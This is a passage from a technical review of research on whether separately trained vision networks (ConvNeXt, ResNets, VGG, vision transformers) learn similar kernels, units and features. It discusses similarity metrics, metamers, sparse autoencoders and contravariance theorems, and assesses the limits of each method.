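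The researchers then fitted an ideal version of each kernel in six ways. When the best of these sets replaced the kernels of a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, accuracy was 65.7%, well below the 76.7% for the eight learned kernels. The difference nearly vanished when the rest of the network could adapt, as networks trained with the ideal kernels frozen reached 82.5%, compared with 82.7% for the eight learned kernels and 82.8% for fully trainable ones. These networks relied partly on trained ones, because they started from pretrained weights and the researchers chose each channel's kernel by looking at a fully trained model.

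The eight types may be general because a trained network mostly uses one that would suit almost any task. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 4,176 of the 6,624 kernels (63%) are closest to the narrow blob. With the fitted width of 0.61 pixels, about half of the blob's weight lies on the central pixel and about 9% on each of its four nearest neighbours. Apart from the added constant, such a kernel passes its channel on with a slight blur.

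### Comparing the weights of ordinary networks

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, separated spatial from channel weights in VGG-11, which uses ordinary convolutions. For each layer, they collected all the spatial filters, one for every pair of input and output channels, and computed their principal components. From the second layer onwards, they found nearly the same few patterns at every depth, though the patterns widened slightly in the deeper layers. The patterns were also similar across filter sizes of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and across networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and ImageNet with random labels.

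The result extends the evidence for shared spatial structure to networks that have no separate depthwise step. It doesn't mean that the networks share individual filters, because quite different sets of filters can have the same principal components, as with the plaid filters in the discussion of vision transformers.

Guth and Ménard then replaced each convolution with fixed spatial filters, made from the first five patterns and their negatives, followed by a learned pointwise layer that mixes channels. This simplified network kept most of the original accuracy.

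Before comparing these weights between networks, Guth and Ménard aligned the responses of the layer below with a Procrustes rotation A. A unit with weights w in the first network corresponds to one with weights Aw in the second. They compared the main patterns among all the rotated weights, after correcting for noise from the limited number of units. The score is 0 for patterns rotated at random and 1 for agreement as close as the noise allows.

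Networks trained on different ImageNet classes, or on different datasets (ImageNet and CIFAR), had similar channel weights over a range of layers. The similarity declined gradually with depth, the pattern Yosinski and colleagues had inferred from accuracy. The comparison used 32 × 32 pixel images and one family of networks, so it doesn't show where similarity declines in larger models.

### Shared kernels and task-specific mixing

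Deep layers can be specific to their task even when their spatial kernels are general, if the specificity lies in how they mix channels. Suppose two networks both have channels for fur, metal and round outlines, and both apply the same slight blur to each channel. One network adds fur and round outlines to get a unit for animal faces, while the other adds metal and round outlines to get a unit for wheels. Copying the kernels from one network to the other does no harm, because the receiving network still learns its own sums. Copying the sums from the wheel network as well would give the animal network a wheel unit.

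The experiment with random labels supports this division. Guth and Ménard trained networks on the same photographs with either true or random labels. The spatial patterns were nearly the same, but the channel weights, which determine how the networks combine channels, had a similarity of only about 0.2. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels had similar channel weights up to the fifth layer.

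Babaiee and colleagues tried to test whether pointwise weights are specific to their task by freezing them and retraining everything else. Accuracy fell sharply even when a network kept its own pointwise weights, from 87.6% to 63.6% on food and from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. The 2014 transfer study attributed this kind of loss to broken cooperation between layers. The loss here is so large that the test can't determine whether the pointwise weights are specific, and the researchers don't draw a conclusion about specificity from it.

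One of their results does conflict with the 2014 findings. They repeated the original experiment on ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, and froze whole layers, including the channel mixing. With all 49 convolutional layers copied from the man-made half, the network kept 92.5% of the accuracy of one trained on the natural half. If the 2014 network had a base accuracy of 65%, its loss of 25 points would mean it kept only about 62% of that accuracy. Shortcut connections don't explain the difference, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have the same kind and kept much less than ResNet-50. If higher accuracy required more specialised layers, the larger and more accurate networks should have transferred worse, not better.

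The tunnel studies could help explain this, since tunnels shorten as the number of classes grows and the source network had 551 classes. But that would not explain why ResNet-18 transferred worse from the same classes. Small networks may have to discard more of what their own task doesn't need than larger networks do. Babaiee and colleagues did not report a self-transfer control for ResNet-50, so it is unclear how much of its remaining loss comes from task-specific features.

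They also object to the logic of the 2014 test. In ResNet-18 they froze the later layers and retrained the earlier ones. If this result were interpreted the way the 2014 results were, it would mean that late layers are general and early ones specific. More likely, early layers that are free to learn can produce the inputs the frozen layers above them need. The accuracy of a partly frozen network depends on how well the remaining layers can compensate, so without a self-transfer control it doesn't measure how general the frozen layers are.

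## Similarity measured layer by layer

The similarity of two trained networks can be measured directly by showing them the same images and comparing their responses one layer at a time. Freezing part of a network and retraining the rest is a less direct test, because the retrained layers can make up for a poor match. Kapoor and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer comparison to four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19). They used the permutation score, which allows units to be reordered, the Procrustes score, which allows a rotation, and the linear score, which allows any linear map.

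The researchers trained each network in pairs that started from different random weights, for 80 epochs on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They compared each layer with the same layer of the other network in its pair, and with every layer of the other architectures.

To save computation, they used only the central position of each channel. Repeating the comparison with a randomly chosen position barely changed the results.

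### How similarity changes with depth

All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth, in every network and on both datasets. Similarity between architectures also fell with depth, and layers at similar relative depths matched best. In the ImageNet networks, the permutation score was between 0.72 and 0.80 in the best layer and between 0.20 and 0.29 in the worst.

The linear score was only slightly higher than the Procrustes score, so stretching some directions and dropping others adds little once a rotation has aligned the two layers. But even the linear score falls with depth, which means a different choice of axes can't explain all the disagreement between deep layers. Some of what one network represents there is missing from the other, or takes a form that a linear map can't recover.

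Not all earlier measurements showed a steady decline. Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-style networks with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and paired their units by correlation. The first and fifth convolutional layers matched best and the fourth matched worst. They suggested a link to the 2014 transfer study, in which splitting a network at its middle layers hurt performance most. Their networks had only five convolutional layers, so one unusual layer affects the trend much more than it would in a ResNet-50.

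In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, a score unaffected by rotations, and found that each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer of a network with different starting weights. Mehrer and colleagues (2020) used representational similarity analysis, the method in Leutenegger's comparisons with brain scans, to study individual differences between networks. Neither method can show whether single units correspond. Kapoor and colleagues used a score that does depend on single units and found the same pairing of layers.

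Human brains show a similar decline. Kapoor and colleagues compared brain scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs and found that the similarity between two people's responses fell from V1 to the higher visual areas.

### Rotating the units of one network

In the rotation test described earlier, a lower permutation score after a random rotation is a sign that two networks share axes. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the layers of the ImageNet networks, before and after such a rotation. The last column shows how far the original score exceeded the rotated one, from the least affected layer to the most affected:

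| | Original units | Rotated units | Excess of original over rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe these percentages as drops, but a score can't drop by 202%. The figures make sense if they are relative to the rotated score, in which case 202% means the original score was about three times as high.

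Separately trained networks therefore share axes as well as geometry. The rotated scores are still far from zero, probably because a few patterns dominate the responses of some layers. Any mixture of units then consists largely of those patterns and correlates with any other mixture. The gap between the original and rotated scores is therefore more informative than the permutation score alone, and a permutation score of 0.7 is not in itself evidence that units correspond.

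The researchers attribute the shared axes to ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. A rotation that keeps every non-negative response non-negative can only reorder the units. This argument assumes that the responses fill the whole non-negative range. If two units gave only pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), rotating them by 10 degrees in either direction would keep every value positive, so ReLU would not fix the axes.

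### What training adds

The first layers of untrained networks are already quite similar to one another. Training changed their Procrustes score little and sometimes lowered it, so their similarity comes more from the architecture and the input than from learning. In the later layers, most of the similarity arose during training.

Most of the increase in similarity came in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The twins may have been following the same path towards a common solution, so the researchers also compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones. Similarity to the fully trained network also rose steeply in the first epoch, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that shared images, architecture and early training dynamics produce most of the similarity, and that the final solution to the task contributes little.

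The evidence for early convergence is strong, but the explanation for it is less certain. One epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs, so a network has plenty of opportunity to learn from the labels. The researchers did not establish when within that epoch the similarity appeared, and they acknowledge that their scores may miss later changes.

The effect does not require labels, since two ResNet-50s with self-supervised training also converged mostly in the first epoch. But labels can matter, as in Guth and Ménard's experiment, where networks trained on true labels had very different channel weights from networks trained on random labels, even though both saw the same photographs.

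### Images unlike the training photographs

Kapoor and colleagues next tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. These include sketches, silhouettes, photographs with inverted colours, and photographs with added noise or scrambled phases. The early layers had about the same Procrustes scores as on ordinary photographs, while the later layers had lower scores.

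The later layers also agreed more on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. This relationship was minimal in the first layers and grew stronger with depth. Both agreement and accuracy could depend on how much of the object survives the alteration, so the relationship doesn't show that agreement makes networks accurate. For example, fully scrambling the phases of a photograph destroys its edges, which leaves no object for two detectors to both respond to.

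The researchers suggest that retraining only a network's later layers might help it handle unfamiliar images better, but they did not test this.

### Images that only one network treats as the same

A similarity score between two networks applies only to the images used to compute it. Suppose a unit in network A computes x and a unit in network B computes x + z, where z measures a fine checkerboard pattern that never occurs in photographs. On photographs, z is always 0 and the two units have a correlation of 1. Adding a strong checkerboard to an image changes B's response but not A's, and a test on photographs can't reveal this difference.

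In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built images that reveal such invariances. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. To make metamers for a network, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one layer responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. If no connections bypass that layer, all later layers also respond in nearly the same way, so the network gives the image the same label as the photograph.

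Researchers made metamers for five ImageNet networks and later for five networks trained on larger datasets. A metamer here is an image synthesised to produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. People usually recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. The result was the same for networks trained without labels.

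Metamers that people failed to recognise were generally also hard for other networks to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those the task requires. Corresponding deep layers in two networks can therefore match well on photographs even though each ignores quite different changes to the image.

The extent of this disagreement depends on the method used to find the images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several networks at once can make them natural-looking and recognisable. The procedure switches between networks every few steps, so an image can't settle into a pattern that works for only one of them. This fits the idea that the networks share the invariances the task requires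 and differ in the others.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that, like metamers, a network treats as unchanged from the original photograph. Other networks recognised its late-layer images far more often than metamers, even though these images were further from the original. Therefore, when other networks fail to recognise a network's metamers, this shows that some of the network's invariances are specific to it, but not what share.

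### Units without a partner

Similarity scores can also mislead on ordinary photographs, because an average over a layer hides the differences between its units. In the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks, the correlation between a unit and its closest match ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. One possible reason they gave for poor matches is that two networks may use different numbers of filters for the same feature, such as six for faces in one and five in the other. A one-to-one pairing must then give the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner.

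Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) show in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* that forced matching can rank two networks in the wrong order. They simulated a reference layer of 100 units and two candidate layers. Candidate A had a counterpart for all 100 reference units, plus 60 units of pure noise. Candidate B had 100 units, 80 of which had a counterpart in the reference. A shares more with the reference, but soft matching, the version of the permutation score for layers of unequal size, gave it a lower score than B (0.339 versus 0.415).

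The error comes from how soft matching weights units. It gives each layer a total weight of 1, divides that weight equally among the layer's units, and requires all of it to be matched. Noise units make up 60 of A's 160 units and so carry 37.5% of its weight, which leaves at most 62.5% for genuine matches. In B, at most 80% can go to genuine matches.

Partial soft matching leaves some of the weight unmatched and averages the correlations over the rest. To choose the fraction s that must match, the researchers plot the cost of matching against the unmatched fraction and look for the sharpest bend in the curve. With s chosen this way, A scored 0.715 and B scored 0.645, which is the correct order.

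Partial matching also discards genuine matches if they are weak. A's full score of 0.339 implies that its true pairs had an average correlation of at most about 0.339/0.625 = 0.54, so a score of 0.715 must come mainly from the stronger pairs. At the extreme, two layers that share only 5 units out of 100 could score close to 1 if s were 0.05, so the score means little without the fraction of units it covers. The researchers acknowledge that the method for choosing s can also fail when the curve has no clear bend.

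In two ResNet-18s with different starting weights, partial matching separated units that corresponded from units that did not. It identified almost the same poorly matched units as a much slower procedure that removes one unit at a time and recomputes the match. The researchers then synthesised images that strongly excited units from the best-matched 10% and the worst-matched 10%. The images looked nearly identical for well-matched pairs and quite different for poorly matched pairs, though the researchers showed only a few examples.

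Randomly rotating one network's responses lowered the score at every matched fraction, including among the best-matched units, so the shared axes in the earlier audit are unlikely to have been an effect of averaging over whole layers.

### Features hidden by superposition

Two units can also match poorly because they mix the same features in different combinations. Longon and colleagues tested this first in small networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Pairs of networks with different starting weights combined the features they shared in different ways, and almost no unit had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. After sparse autoencoders had separated the features, the soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. The score fell for the networks with 8 units, perhaps because they had few features in common.

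The researchers also applied the method to pairs of ImageNet networks. In ResNet-50, separating the features lowered the similarity score in a middle layer and raised it in a deep layer. They suggest that middle layers contain simpler features with little superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of separating features there. Part of the decline in unit-level similarity with depth may therefore come from increasing superposition rather than from the features becoming more different.

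This conclusion rests on very few layers. Nobody knows the true features of a ResNet-50, and the autoencoder may have constructed new features that happen to match, as Longon and colleagues acknowledge.

Superposition also affected the linear score. Separated features from one network generally predicted the other network's ordinary units better than the first network's ordinary units did. Separating the features in both networks gave worse predictions than using ordinary units in both, probably because each autoencoder adds its own errors. The score after separation therefore depends on the quality of the autoencoders as well as on what the networks share.

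### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla present early convergence as a challenge to the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so networks that succeed must resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into theorems about networks with ReLU or a smooth variant of it. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one's responses into the other's without merging distinct responses. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from their scale.

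According to the first theorem, weak alignment in two successive layers forces the units in the earlier layer to match, provided that the task uses them. In the example of units a and b and their rotations c and d, the two networks are weakly aligned before ReLU. After ReLU, the rotated network responds identically to two images that the first network still distinguishes. If the first network's next layer uses that difference, no map of the permitted kind can relate the two networks' next layers.

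A ReLU unit counts as used if its input is positive for some images and negative for others, and if it has an effect on the next layer. Let d be the number of units in the layer and m the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can reach the same loss. Then

share of matched units ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 512 units and the task requires at least 384, at least 75% must match. The ratio of required units to total units, m/d, measures how hard the task is for that layer. Yamins and Nayebi guess that this ratio is often moderate or high in real networks, and propose estimating it by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

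The second theorem assumes weak alignment only in the last layer compared. If no layer has redundant units, the units must also match in every earlier layer, except for weight settings so rare that a random choice would never hit them. Training does not choose weights at random, and the researchers leave open whether it tends towards these exceptions.

Real networks never agree exactly, so a further theorem allows for error. Let e be the mismatch in the last layer s, and L the most that one step back towards the input can multiply an error. Let θ be how closely two units must agree to count as matched. For a layer r with d units,

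share of matched units ≥ 1 − e² · (L_r · … · L_(s−1))² / ((1 − θ)² · d).

With e = 1, θ = 0.9, d = 512 and L = 1.5 at every step, the theorem guarantees that at least 56% of units match one layer back and at least 1% match two layers back. Three layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. If L is greater than 1, the guarantee is strongest near the output, whereas measured similarity is strongest near the input. The theorem sets only a minimum, so the measurements don't contradict it, but they suggest that the early layers of real networks agree mainly for other reasons.

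Yamins and Nayebi cite the audit in support of their theory because its permutation scores are well above chance, but their main argument does not address the finding that similarity levels off after the first epoch. That finding doesn't refute the theorems, which concern networks that have reached a certain loss, not when they become similar. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that difficulty causes the similarity, because m, the number of matching units the theorem guarantees, can only stay the same or grow as the loss falls during training.

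However, the audit tracked training with the Procrustes score, which does not change when the units are rotated. The theorems are about matches between units, and those matches could have kept improving without affecting the score.

The rotation test gives the theory some support. Original scores exceeded rotated scores by a larger margin on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 in all four architectures. In VGG-19, for example, the margin ranged from 42% to 90% on ImageNet and from 2% to 35% on CIFAR-100. The theory predicts this difference if ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, is the harder task. But the two datasets also differ in image size and number of photographs, and the original permutation scores were not consistently higher on ImageNet. A cleaner test would be to train pairs of networks on the same photographs with coarse and fine labels, and track the permutation score before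 and after rotation from the first epoch onwards.

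## Convolutional networks compared with vision transformers

The four networks in the layer-by-layer comparison are all convolutional, so some of the features they share could come from their built-in structure alone. The attention layers in vision transformers lack that structure, so comparing the two kinds of network tests how much of the similarity depends on it.

### Centred kernel alignment

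Layers of a convolutional network and a transformer differ in size and have no obvious pairing. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, therefore compared how the layers arrange a set of images. Let X be a layer's responses, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let K = XXᵀ. The entry K_ij is large if images i and j produce similar responses. A second layer, with responses Y, gives L = YYᵀ. After subtracting the row and column averages from both tables, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

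CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between the tables. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated, and it doesn't change if one rotates the units or scales them all by the same factor.

A low CKA can mean that two networks emphasise different features, not that they have different ones. For example, two layers might be compared on four photographs: an animal indoors, an animal outdoors, a vehicle indoors and a vehicle outdoors. The first layer has a single unit with responses 1, 1, −1, −1, which separates animals from vehicles. The second layer has the same unit and another with responses 1, −1, 1, −1, which separates indoors from outdoors. The CKA between the layers is 0.71. Doubling the responses of the indoor–outdoor unit lowers the CKA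 to 0.24, although the second layer still contains everything in the first.

### Which layers correspond

Raghu and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers of several sizes, mostly on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. They counted every intermediate step, including normalisation, as a layer, so each network has many more layers than blocks.

The lower half of the ResNet, about 60 layers, resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled approximately the next third. The transformer's highest layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, which Raghu and colleagues attribute to the class token, the extra vector passed to the classifier. Other pairs showed the same pattern. For example, the lowest 100 layers of a ResNet-152 were most similar to the lowest 30 of the largest transformer.

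The paper's comparison shows that the early layers of the two architectures have clear counterparts, though the ResNet needs many more layers to reach similar representations, and that the match is worst at the top of the transformer. The survey by Lu and colleagues reports nearly the opposite, with divergence in early layers and convergence in later ones. This may be based on a remark in the paper that the lower layers of the two networks compute their representations differently.

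### Early attention and skip connections

A transformer can combine distant parts of an image from its first block, while a ResNet does so only gradually. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head weights the patches separately. Raghu and colleagues measured each head's range as the average distance between patches, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, and all heads in the highest layers were global.

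Local attention heads account for much of the vision transformer's resemblance to a ResNet. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the transformer's first block with the ResNet's lower layers, and found that similarity, measured by CKA, fell steadily as the heads' average attention distance grew. Training on ImageNet alone left the lower layers without this local attention and gave much lower accuracy in the larger transformers. Transformers can therefore learn the locality that is built into convolution, but these ones needed a lot of data to do so. Some of the resemblance may not come from learned features, since even untrained layers that sum over neighbouring patches tend to align.

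The amount of training data affected the features of the lower layers less than those of the higher layers. In transformers trained on 10% of JFT-300M, the lower layers were already very similar to those of a transformer trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed much more data to become similar, especially in the larger model.

The layers of a transformer also resemble each other more than those of a ResNet, whose layers fall into distinct stages. Part of the reason is the skip connection, which adds a block's output f(z) to its input z. If the two are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with z when z is three times as long as f(z), and 0.71 when they are equally long. Raghu and colleagues found that z was much longer relative to f(z) in the transformer than in a ResNet-50.

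To test the explanation, they trained transformers without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle. The similarity between layers is thus largely a result of the architecture. This similarity also makes it less meaningful to compare a ResNet and a transformer at the same relative depth, because many transformer layers may match a given ResNet layer almost equally well.

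### What transformer units respond to

CKA can't show whether a transformer has edge or object units. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues looked for them in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) using feature visualisation, which synthesises images that raise one unit's total activation over all patches. The method worked on units in the MLP, after the activation function. On the keys, queries and values, the vectors used in attention, it mostly produced fine-grained, meaningless patterns.

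Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to size. The MLP has four times as many units as the other parts have dimensions, so those dimensions have to mix more features. Another possible reason is that the MLP units have a privileged basis.

As in convolutional networks, MLP units in the early layers of vision transformers responded to edges and textures, those in later layers to parts of objects, and those in the deepest layers to whole objects. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained informative images from 38 models, including several transformer variants, and judged them by eye. This comparison shows that the same kinds of feature appear in the same order, but not that any transformer unit matches a particular convolutional unit. The Rosetta studies described earlier found such matches by pairing units of ResNets and transformers with units of the same generators.

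The transformer units are also local, although attention doesn't require it. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, a gravel unit in the fifth block is active on the gravel and not on the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues found this locality in every block except the last, where a shopping-cart unit was active almost evenly across the image.

To test whether the last block spreads information across all patches, they applied the final classifier, which normally reads the class token, to each of the other patches. It reached 75.75% accuracy on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. Raghu and colleagues had found that single patches of a standard transformer stayed tied to their positions and classified images poorly. The results are hard to compare directly because the experiments used different models, and Raghu and colleagues trained new classifiers on ten images per class.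 If the last block does spread information evenly, comparing its activation maps with a ResNet's position by position would miss units that respond to the same objects.

The two architectures can use similar units differently. With only the background of a photograph visible, the Base transformer had the correct label among its top five predictions for 31.6% of images, compared with 18.7% for ResNet-50. With only the foreground visible, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that their foreground boxes include a little background around the object. The transformers also lost less accuracy when blurring removed fine detail, which fits the differences in texture reliance described earlier.

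Training with text changed the units more visibly than architecture did. In a CLIP transformer, Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit for death, which responds to skulls, tombstones and bloody weapons, and one for music, which responds to disco balls, speakers and record players. Others respond to views from above or to many copies of one object. Transformers trained only as classifiers had no such units. The convolutional CLIP models have units that respond to both a person's photograph and their written name, so training on images with text seems to produce units for abstract associations in both architectures.

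### Comparing concepts between two networks

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare networks one concept at a time. They take the images that a network assigns to one class, cut them into patches, and approximate the network's responses A₁ as

A₁ ≈ U₁W₁.

Each row of W₁ is a direction in the layer, which they call a concept, and U₁ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. They then fit a linear map with few non-zero weights to predict U₁ from the other network's responses, A₂. If the predicted strengths of a concept correlate with the actual ones, the second network represents it too. In one example, two networks share a concept for sky, but only one represents the tail of a blue jay well.

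Kondapaneni and colleagues compare a ResNet-50 with a small transformer of roughly equal accuracy, as well as pairs of networks within each architecture. Unlike CKA, their method identifies which concepts differ between two networks. To test whether a difference matters, they replace the real strengths of a concept in the first network with the predicted ones and check whether that network's answer changes. They conclude that concepts poorly represented in one of the models explain part of the difference between them.

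As with linear alignment, a concept can count as shared even if the second network has no unit for it. Two networks can also match on the images that most strongly activate a concept but differ on the rest. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore show the patches where the prediction was much too high or too low, which the usual display of top images would leave out.

### One dictionary for three transformers

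Another approach is to train one sparse autoencoder on several networks at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this with the final layers of three models: DINOv2, which is self-supervised; SigLIP, which learned from images with text; and a classifier trained on ImageNet. All three are transformers, so the results can show which features recur across training methods, but not whether they recur across architectures.

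The autoencoder has 6,144 entries and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model i turns its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into a sparse code Z, and the decoders D⁽ʲ⁾ use that code to reconstruct the activations of all three models. The loss adds up the three errors:

loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z·D⁽ʲ⁾‖.

An entry lowers the loss most if it represents something present in all three. The resulting entries include ones for yellow, curves, dog faces and animals' open jaws.

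To measure how widely the models share an entry, Thasarathan and colleagues computed the share pᵢ of its activations that came from each model, and then the entropy

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3.

An entry that all three models activate equally often scores 1. An entry that two models activate equally often and the third never activates scores log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63. The scores had two peaks, one at 1 with over 1,000 entries and another at about 0.6. Few entries belonged to a single model. Most of the DINOv2-only entries described concern geometry, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the top faces of boxes.

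An entry can be active equally often in the models without being active on the same patches. For the 100 or so entries that contribute most to the reconstruction, 50% to 80% of activations occurred in all three models at once, and the proportion was lower for less important entries. The number of joint activations correlated with importance, at 0.63 overall and 0.89 among entries with more than 1,000 joint activations. Part of this correlation is built in, because an entry that is active on many patches has more chances of a joint activation and also a higher average activation, which raises its measured importance.

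Patch-by-patch counts can also miss agreement between networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that some features of a CLIP transformer are most active away from the part of the image that causes the activation. A "despair" feature was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face caused the activation. They judged by hand that about 14% of the first 100 features in layer 22 behaved this way, compared with very few in the layers before the ninth. Two transformers could therefore detect the same thing in a deep layer but record it at different patches.

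The joint objective favours shared entries, so Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model and matched its entries with those in the shared dictionary. For the ImageNet classifier, 38% of entries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 26% for DINOv2, 23% for SigLIP and none for random vectors. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But autoencoders trained separately on the same model may also differ from each other.

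### Different dictionaries from the same network

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this instability in DINOv2 and SigLIP. He trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting weights and paired their features so that the directions matched as closely as possible. He then removed a feature from the layer, separately removed its partner from another autoencoder, and compared the changes δ₁ and δ₂ in the model's final output. The pair passed if

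Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25.

A partner with an effect in the same direction but half the size just passes.

| Model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 40.5% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. Many features therefore reflect the network and not just one run of the autoencoder. But halving the dictionary raised the proportion that passed from 40.5% to 69.9%, so this result depends heavily on dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Combining up to eight features of the second autoencoder barely raised the number of passes, so most failures probably do not come from one feature splitting into a few. The autoencoders learned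 from only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give more stable dictionaries.

When a feature seems to be missing from one network, the autoencoder may have failed to find it. If only about 41% of the features in one SigLIP dictionary have an equivalent in another dictionary for the same layer, a similar match rate between SigLIP and a ResNet would not show that the two networks differ. A fair comparison needs the match rate between dictionaries of the same network as its reference.

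### Features that move between layers

A transformer's features can also change layers during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted autoencoders to the class token at each layer and at many points in training. They compared features by how similarly the features ranked the test images. They then computed each feature's centre, the average of the layers where it was detectable, weighted by similarity. A feature found equally in layers 6 and 8 has its centre at 7. If it later appears equally in layers 4 and 6, its centre has moved two layers towards the input.

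Järve and colleagues counted a feature as migrating if it shifted by more than one layer. Most migration happened early in training and moved features towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where it was strongest. At most 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch moved deeper. Features also became more specific. The share of active features that responded mainly to one class rose from 70 of 825 at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300.

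Features in the deeper layers settled into a fixed layer sooner than those in the early layers. This seems to conflict with a 2017 study, cited by Lu and colleagues, in which the lower layers converged first, but the two results come from different measures. A layer can stop changing overall while individual features remain detectable in several layers. This is likely in a transformer because skip connections carry the class token through the first half of the network with little change.

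The autoencoders could also produce some of the pattern. In DINOv2, Li found far fewer reproducible features at layer 6 than at layer 11. If the same holds for the tiny transformer, features from its earlier layers would seem less stable because the autoencoders recover them less reliably. Järve and colleagues reduce this risk by also applying each autoencoder unchanged to other layers and epochs, and using the better of the two similarity scores. They studied one supervised model and leave the comparison of several random starts to future work, so it is not known whether the same features move the same way in a second transformer.
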